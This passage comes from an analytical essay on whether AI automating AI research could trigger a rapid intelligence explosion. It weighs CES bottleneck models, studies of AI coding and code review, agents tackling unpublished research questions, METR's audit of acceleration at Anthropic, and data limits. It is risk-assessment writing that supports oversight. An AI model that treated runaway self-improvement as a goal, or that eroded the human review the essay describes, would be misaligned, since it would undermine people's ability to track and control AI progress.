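According to the summary, automation could also add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in labour, for which the CES formula with equal weights gives a speed-up of 2 to 32 times. The case for preparing doesn't depend on the top of that range, because an explosion could do enough harm to be worth preparing for even if it were fairly unlikely.

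The paper's 22 authors add authority to the warning, but they did not make 22 independent estimates. Forethought's Tom Davidson is one of them, so their agreement is not a separate check on his numbers. Other experts doubt that the process has begun. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that some observers see AI companies' growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

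GovAI's summary recommends that governments require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast progress is, and how they allocate research spending. Repeating these reports as automation advances would show whether progress keeps pace with the supply of AI labour, which interviews and thought experiments cannot establish in advance.

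## Trials and field studies of AI-assisted research and coding

AI has already greatly reduced the work of writing code, and several groups of researchers have measured how this affected the later steps of software development. They mostly studied ordinary software, where the later steps depend more on human attention than on chips. Their results therefore show how a bottleneck shifts from one step to another and how people respond, but provide little evidence of how much scarce compute would limit progress.

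### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before the changes go into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

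The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months, and removed everything that affected the whole company in a given month. Other methods put the average effect over the period between 14% and 42%. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so no method can determine the exact size of the effect.

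Reviewers could not keep up when the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment about twice as many as before.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
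| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Careful human review grew roughly in line with headcount, as Amdahl's law would predict for a step that AI hadn't sped up. But the company also let much of its work skip that review, which the law doesn't account for. Changes that did get a human comment took longer. The slowest tenth of them needed at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

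It is unclear whether this lowered the quality of the company's code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The study had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Those problems may still appear, in which case the harm to quality was only delayed. If they don't, some of the human review was unnecessary and the bottleneck was partly habit.

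AI review may not help as much elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against AI review, since people with the longest backlogs may be the most likely to try it.

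Human review had declined less in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI in public. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces of AI. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap.

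At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software closer to the point where it reaches users. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared the changes in their output. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the initial burst of experimenting.

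One study examined three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write code under supervision; and autonomous agents, which take on whole tasks. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only 30%.

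| Measure of output | Rise with autocomplete | Further rise with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES formulas, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. A σ of 0.25 fits the autocomplete figures best, which makes these two inputs strong complements. This σ describes how far code can replace the human work of reviewing and assembling it. It differs from the σ between cognitive labour and experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from AI companies' purchases.

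In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. The model has only two fitted numbers, so its limit is rough, but the comparison illustrates that any such limit holds only while AI doesn't help with the steps that cause it.

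Demand may also be a constraint. Developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps did not rise, and the same was true of Google's and Chrome's stores. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no attention to spare, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. This limit matters much less for AI self-improvement, because an AI company can use a better training method as soon as it works, without finding customers for it.

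### Other reasons for the gap

Something other than a bottleneck could explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job, which inflates the top row of the table but can't explain why releases rose less than commits. Developers might also have started committing their work in smaller pieces, but the number of lines per commit did not fall.

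A more serious problem is that the rows describe different people. Demirer and colleagues measure each developer's change relative to their earlier output, so they must exclude anyone who had released nothing before adopting the tool. By their sample counts, the estimate for releases includes only about 12% of the developers who adopted agents. These are probably more established developers, whom AI may help less at every stage. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active. A drop from 62% to 20% is still large, though much smaller than one from 109% to 20%. Demirer and colleagues report that the pattern holds at every level of activity, so differences between developers are unlikely to explain all of it.

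Some developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy project, which would exaggerate the rise in commits. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a software packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits stayed about 23% higher in the long run, a much smaller rise than with agents.

Releases also take time, and their number was still rising gradually over the 30 weeks, so the final effect could be larger. Each release also counts once, regardless of its contents. A team that ships a new version every month will probably keep doing so even if each version has twice as many improvements. The size of a unit can change substantially: at the company with the doubling target, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Counting releases equally is probably the most serious objection, because it could produce a large gap without any bottleneck.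 The gain does seem to shrink before it reaches users, but 30% may well understate how much more software reached them.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

In research, unlike in much ordinary coding, nobody knows in advance what a good result would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers weren't online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

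For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own thinking, and a separate budget for chips to run its experiments. The original authors then graded each paper as they would a conference submission, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers objected instead to the choice of data and experiments, which one called "bizarre", and to conclusions that didn't follow from the results.

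Both agents settled on an approach far too early. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither started over.

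One agent used just over a third of its credit and the other about 40%. Neither used all the computing available for its experiments, so chips did not limit them. The agents lacked judgement about which experiments were worth running and when to give up. That kind of thinking was still the scarce input in these runs, even though each agent could have bought more than twice as much thinking as it did. The CES formula cannot show this because it treats cognitive labour as a single quantity, L.

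A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation less well. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor planning, because the agent began larger tests only after spending most of the money. It might still have done better with a bigger budget.

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. Before the trial, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and if that applied to each paper separately, two rejections were about as likely as not. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. The agents had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed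 them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits that model's abilities in AI research.

The logs are better evidence than the grades because they show how the agents failed, and nearly the same failures recurred with a different model and different surrounding software. But the logs cover only one kind of research, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended questions.

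### Tasks with a cheap score

Agents do far better when a computer can grade each attempt. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 about 52 times. An agent on this task can change a few lines, time a run and keep whatever helps. It needs little judgement, because the running time shows whether a change helped, and little compute, because each trial is short.

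The 52-fold speedup is for one program, not for research as a whole, and it depends on how slow that program was to begin with. Engineers at AI companies have already tuned the code for their largest training runs, so the same skill would probably speed up that code much less.

An automatic score can also take a lot of compute to obtain. A large model's accuracy is easy to measure, but testing each new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Agents doing this work could keep trying things without much judgement, but they would run short of compute. Which input is scarce therefore depends on the task.

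AI reviewers might make some open-ended research easy to score. If a reviewer could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, companies could train agents to satisfy it, and the agents' judgement might improve as quickly as their coding has. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it, because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

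### Varying compute and labour at random

None of these studies varied experiment compute and labour separately, so none could measure how far one can replace the other. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues suggested varying the amount of AI labour. A workable trial could vary both at once.

A laboratory would choose a measurable goal, such as cutting by a fifth the compute needed to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy. It would start many projects from the same code and randomly assign each to one of six groups, with either 1 or 10 units of experiment compute and 1, 10 or 100 AI agents. The agents would run on separate chips, so that no project could use its agents' compute for extra experiments. The laboratory would record how long each project took to reach the goal. Because every project would have the same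 goal, groups that progressed faster would not be measured on harder problems. The laboratory would then test whether the improvements also worked on a much larger model.

With equal weights on the two inputs, the CES formula predicts these speeds, relative to the smallest group:

| Experiment compute | AI agents | Speed if σ is 0.5 | Speed if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
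| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 32 |

If σ is 1, going from 10 agents to 100 makes research 3.2 times faster at either level of compute. If σ is 0.5, the same increase makes research only 9% faster when chips are scarce but 82% faster when they are plentiful. If compute is the bottleneck, extra agents should therefore help more when they have more chips. If the agents lack judgement, as in the two NeurIPS runs, neither extra agents nor extra chips would help much in any group.

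If identical projects typically differ in speed by a factor of 2.7, the laboratory would need about 14 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 on the step from 10 agents to 100 with scarce chips. It would need more than 100 to tell 0.83 from 1, which is the difference between a ceiling of 32 and no ceiling. Small models would make a trial of that size affordable, but a trial on small models could miss a shortage of near-frontier experiments altogether.

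Nobody appears to have published such a trial as of early October 2026. The closest result may be a comparison within the NeurIPS study. In pilot runs on the same two questions, Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 with its extended reasoning switched off. When they switched it on, the literature reviews and writing improved, but the agents still gave up on promising ideas too early. The researchers also revised the agents' instructions between the runs, so the extended reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

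## Records from inside AI companies

No one has yet run a randomised trial of AI-assisted AI research, so the most direct evidence comes from the companies that do it. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that most of the increase is due to AI.

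### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes much of METR's assessment, including a list of the records METR saw. The records covered gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic held back a few items because it considered them too sensitive.

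The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models therefore improved about as much in the last year as in the two years before that.

The unreleased models matter to this result because, from the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

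METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this estimate very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

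METR also looked for outside limits and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the best available evidence against the claim that a shortage of some outside input will soon limit progress, since METR saw records that nobody else outside the company has seen. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Its standard was also fairly easy to meet, because a shortage of chips could slow research a great deal without preventing progress.

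### How much weight the doubling can bear

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

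*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, describes disagreements within the team about that judgement. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of growing compute, which makes the conclusion somewhat more credible.

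The result also depends on the baseline years. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate for those years were 25% higher, the acceleration would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

The dates METR gave the models also matter, because the comparison is fair only if all the models are dated the same way. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Suppose an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training. If companies usually wait three months before a release, a year's progress would appear to take nine months, and the pace would seem a third faster than it was.

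The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or fixed rules can grade. METR is less sure how far it extends to broader, vaguer work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished research questions were good at engineering but gave up on promising ideas too early. Test scores could rise twice as fast without much improvement in agents' judgement about when to give up on an idea.

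The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

The 1.9 figure also can't show whether the pace is still rising, because it compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. It fits a single step up to a new steady pace as well as it fits the start of a runaway loop. To tell these apart, METR would need to show that the rate rose again between successive models, and there is little public evidence of a further rise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

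### The chips behind the experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that experiment compute may have grown faster instead. He argues that we should expect this, because researchers who produce more ideas have more to test.

His model makes software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

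Suppose AI makes researchers K times more productive. Each extra chip is then worth more to the company, because there are more good ideas to test on it. If chip prices stay constant, the company should keep buying until experiment compute has also grown K-fold, and software progress then becomes K times faster. With a K of 4, the extra thinking alone would make progress 2.1 times faster, and the extra chips would multiply that by 1.9, for a combined speedup of 4.

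On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that gain and chips for 45%. If the 80% that METR credits to AI is split the same way, 44% is due to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% still comes from other causes.

Remarks by Anthropic's staff fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats several remarks quoted in the post. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked, and a third said "claudification" let them try many more experiments at once. Easier coding seems to have shifted the bottleneck towards chips, much as faster coding overloaded human reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied. But the first researcher also named ideas as a bottleneck,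 so at least one kind of thinking is still scarce at Anthropic.

These remarks don't contradict METR's finding that experiment compute will not prevent progress over the next year. Researchers can be short of chips every day while the company keeps adding more. Tadepalli reads the finding this way, and if he is right, it shows only that Anthropic can overcome the limit for now by buying more chips. How long it can do so depends on the supply of hardware.

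Tadepalli's split depends on the price of chips. Anthropic has to buy extra compute or take it from training and paying customers, and both probably become more expensive as it uses more. If so, Anthropic would have bought less compute than the model predicts, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount used doubles. Both this calculation and the next seem to treat AI and experiment compute as the only causes, so AI's share starts at 55% instead of 44%.

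Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. AI's share could be 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli thinks this very unlikely, because he expects leading companies to argue every month about how to divide their compute. That seems right for chips a company already has, but less convincing for chips it would need to buy, since Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it has always been short of compute. His assumption of a constant price is the weakest part of the argument, because a company that can't get more chips at the market price in effect faces a steeply rising cost.

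Tadepalli's choice of exponents is easier to defend. METR's 80% would hold if labour had a weight of 90%, but companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, which suggests that labour's weight is below 55%. If it were a third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending, AI would get only 27% of the credit and experiment compute 53%. Tadepalli also considers the case where labour and compute are complements, as the staff remarks suggest. AI's share then stays below 75% even if the cost of compute quadruples with every doubling.

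He allows that METR may have counted the extra chips as an effect of AI, because they became worth buying only once AI was producing more ideas to test. That is reasonable for estimating what would happen to Anthropic's research without AI, but an estimate of how a software-only loop would fare on a fixed stock of chips has to leave their effect out. The choice also matters for regulation, because if experiment compute contributed a large part of the acceleration, limits on it would slow research more than METR's 80% suggests.

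### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

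It is also unclear what people mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, strictly defines a fourfold uplift as AI being as useful to the company as having its technical staff, without AI, do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. A researcher who now writes code 12 times faster might sincerely answer "12" and still be far short of a fourfold uplift by this definition.

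Counting code gives an equally uncertain answer. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates their real gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) lists possible reasons, including that coding with AI is fun, so people may write programs that add nothing to the research.

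A rough calculation, which is not METR's or Anthropic's, gives the uplift needed for a measured acceleration of 1.9. Suppose that half of earlier progress came from software and half from growing training compute, and that training compute kept growing at its old pace. Software progress must then have become 2.8 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9. If experiment compute also stayed on its old path, the required uplift with Tadepalli's exponents is 2.8^(1/0.55), or about 6.5. If experiment compute instead rose in step with uplift, as he thinks it should have, an uplift of 2.8 is enough. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval.

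| Overall acceleration | Software acceleration | Uplift needed without extra experiment compute | Uplift needed if experiment compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 | 4.6 | 16 | 4.6 |

These figures assume that uplift and the chips bought because of it caused the whole acceleration. If they caused only 80% of it, the 6.5 falls to about 5.

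Anthropic's prospectus suggests a value between the two right-hand columns. The company spent about five times as much on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while Epoch AI had estimated that experiment compute usually grows three- to fourfold a year. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew as fast as that spending, it ended the year at 1.25 to 1.7 times the level expected from the usual trend. An uplift of roughly 4 to 5.5 would then be enough, and the extra chips would account for between a tenth and a quarter of the software acceleration, well below the 45% in Tadepalli's model. The true share could easily be outside that range, because the spending includes training runs and the cost of running Claude, falling chip prices would make compute grow faster than spending, and Anthropic's own trend may have differed from the field's.

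Cotra's estimate is higher, at around 10. She starts from software progress that is two to three times as fast and gives labour and experiment compute about equal weight, so the uplift has to be the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9. She then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. METR's July note contains a lower guess, about 3.5, but this is the uplift needed to double research output, not overall progress in the models. The guess is consistent with Tadepalli's exponent for labour, which implies that an uplift of 3.5 makes software research twice as fast.

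Cotra finds it striking that her figure of 10 is so close to the 12 that staff report. The match only weakly supports either number, since she stresses that much more or much less is plausible, and the polls may have measured something else.

If the uplift really were 12, a shortage of chips would limit a software-only loop. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and no extra chips, 12 times the labour would speed up software progress 3.9 times and overall progress about 2.5 times. With the manufacturing elasticity of about 0.7, software progress would speed up only 2.9 times, which matches the measured acceleration almost exactly. At that elasticity, software progress could never exceed about seven times its old pace without more chips, however good the AI researchers became. An uplift of 6.5 would instead fit an elasticity of 1, at which there is no ceiling. Until someone measures uplift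 properly, a doubling of progress is compatible with both sides of the argument about compute bottlenecks.

The amount of extra compute matters just as much. If uplift was only 2.8 and experiment compute rose in step with it, Anthropic's progress without the extra compute would have been about 1.4 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic may soon have better data on uplift. Tech Trenches reports that the company has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Its staff and chips would change little in two weeks, so comparing research just before and just after the wait could isolate what the new model adds. Two weeks is a short time to measure research, and the rule exempts safety work, but repeating the comparison for several models would give better evidence than another poll.

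### How the companies measure automation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

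The index measures how work is divided, not how fast it gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which agrees with what staff told METR. In extrapolating, Todd also assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude has already taken over, but the hardest tasks will probably be automated last.

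Anthropic reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Claude also succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

OpenAI's records suggest slower progress towards autonomy. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam cites later internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October, the real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew longer far more slowly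 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. He takes this as further evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do.

Naam's data are a useful check because nobody designed the tasks to be easy to grade, but they don't refute METR's finding. The two results come from different companies, since Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. They also measure different things. An assistant that needs frequent correction can still let a researcher test many more ideas, and Anthropic's staff say they use it this way. Frequent correction is a bigger problem for a loop in which AI does all the thinking, because that requires systems that rarely need correcting.

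The efficiency of the algorithms would be a more direct measure of software progress. Anthropic showed investors a chart of its compute multiplier for pretraining from July 2024 to October 2026. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential progress would appear as a straight line. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, sees the line curving upwards, which would mean that efficiency is growing faster than exponentially.

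If the curve is accurate, it is better evidence of acceleration than the comparison of two rates, because it follows one kind of progress over many months. But the axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points are only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab of MIT said this left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee dismissed the footnote as routine legal text. Even an accurate curve couldn't show that software alone caused the acceleration, because Anthropic was also adding chips for experiments. Coxon acknowledged that the chart doesn't strictly imply a software-only explosion.

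Investors also saw a claim that "compute efficiency" had risen more than fourfold since early 2025. This measures revenue per unit of compute, so higher prices or busier chips could raise it without better algorithms. OpenAI has published a different measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. In *AI #197*, thezvi says the company proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. It would help separate software gains from hardware gains only if OpenAI also disclosed the compute used for each model.

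Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the year. In August its risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. In September the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, but still not clearly at double.

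In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

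By its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its safety policy defines that threshold by two conditions. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already met both. The first is doubtful, because the 1.9 figure is only an estimate and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. The second depends on Tadepalli's question of whether to credit AI with the effect of chips the company bought because AI had given its researchers more to test.

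## Data and calendar time

METR saw no data shortage at Anthropic that would prevent progress over the next 12 months, but for now human experts can supply much of what the models learn from. If AI did all the research and surpassed those experts, it would have to produce its own training data. It would also have to wait for some steps to finish, however many copies were running.

Researchers mention data less often than compute as a limit. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers in 16 interviews named possible limits on AI's progress towards doing research by itself. Compute came up in 11 of those interviews and data in five. One researcher who could see no other limit said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

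### Answers that a computer can check

Language models first learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. For mathematics and code, companies use synthetic data as a partial substitute.

Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 mathematics problems 100 times, and a program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones. If 5% of attempts succeed, this leaves 5,000 correct solutions, and training on them makes the model better at similar problems. For code, the program runs tests instead. Checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it, so the program can select training data that is better than the model's typical work.

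A model can produce its own training data by attempting problems and keeping the solutions that pass a check. This eases a shortage of data but requires more chips. At a success rate of 5%, each correct solution takes 20 attempts on average. Harder problems teach the model more but take more attempts, such as 10,000 at a success rate of 0.01%. The check can also miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

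Games are the easiest case, because the rules determine who has won. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on both sides of the dispute over data, notes that the program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Learning this way works badly when feedback is slow, expensive or disputed. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Two lawyers may disagree about which contract is better, and nobody can tell whether a plan for running a company over several decades is good until those decades have passed.

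In AI research, a training program's running time is easy to measure, but a decision to spend six more months on a line of research is much harder to score.

### The case that data will slow the loop

Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI research consists of many skills people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, running huge clusters of chips and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done, so the ability to learn more from each example won't help where there are no examples.

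Companies could create the missing data, but Reed expects this to take months or years. He imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. AI developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years.

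Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that AI could learn from far less data, since people already do. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its driverless cars. Davidson expects automated researchers to quickly achieve much better sample efficiency (learning more from each example).

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds to sceptics who doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would work in the physical world. It distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Developers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. These examples are a good reason to expect a better learning algorithm to be widely useful,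 but they are weaker evidence about whether AI researchers would find one soon.

If AI needs better sample efficiency to become a good researcher, it can't rely on its own research to provide that efficiency. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because examples of good research judgement are scarce. Its confidence applies to the period after AI alone can make as much research progress as people alone. Reed's TSMC example is about chip manufacturing, which a software-only loop doesn't need. The two sides therefore disagree less about that loop than they seem to, and their strongest arguments apply to different stages.

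### Slower steps that still get shorter

Forethought expects two data problems to slow AI self-improvement once it has started. The first is that companies now rely largely on human skill to improve their data. They filter out poor text or pay experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training the next model on the result. That takes more chips and effort.

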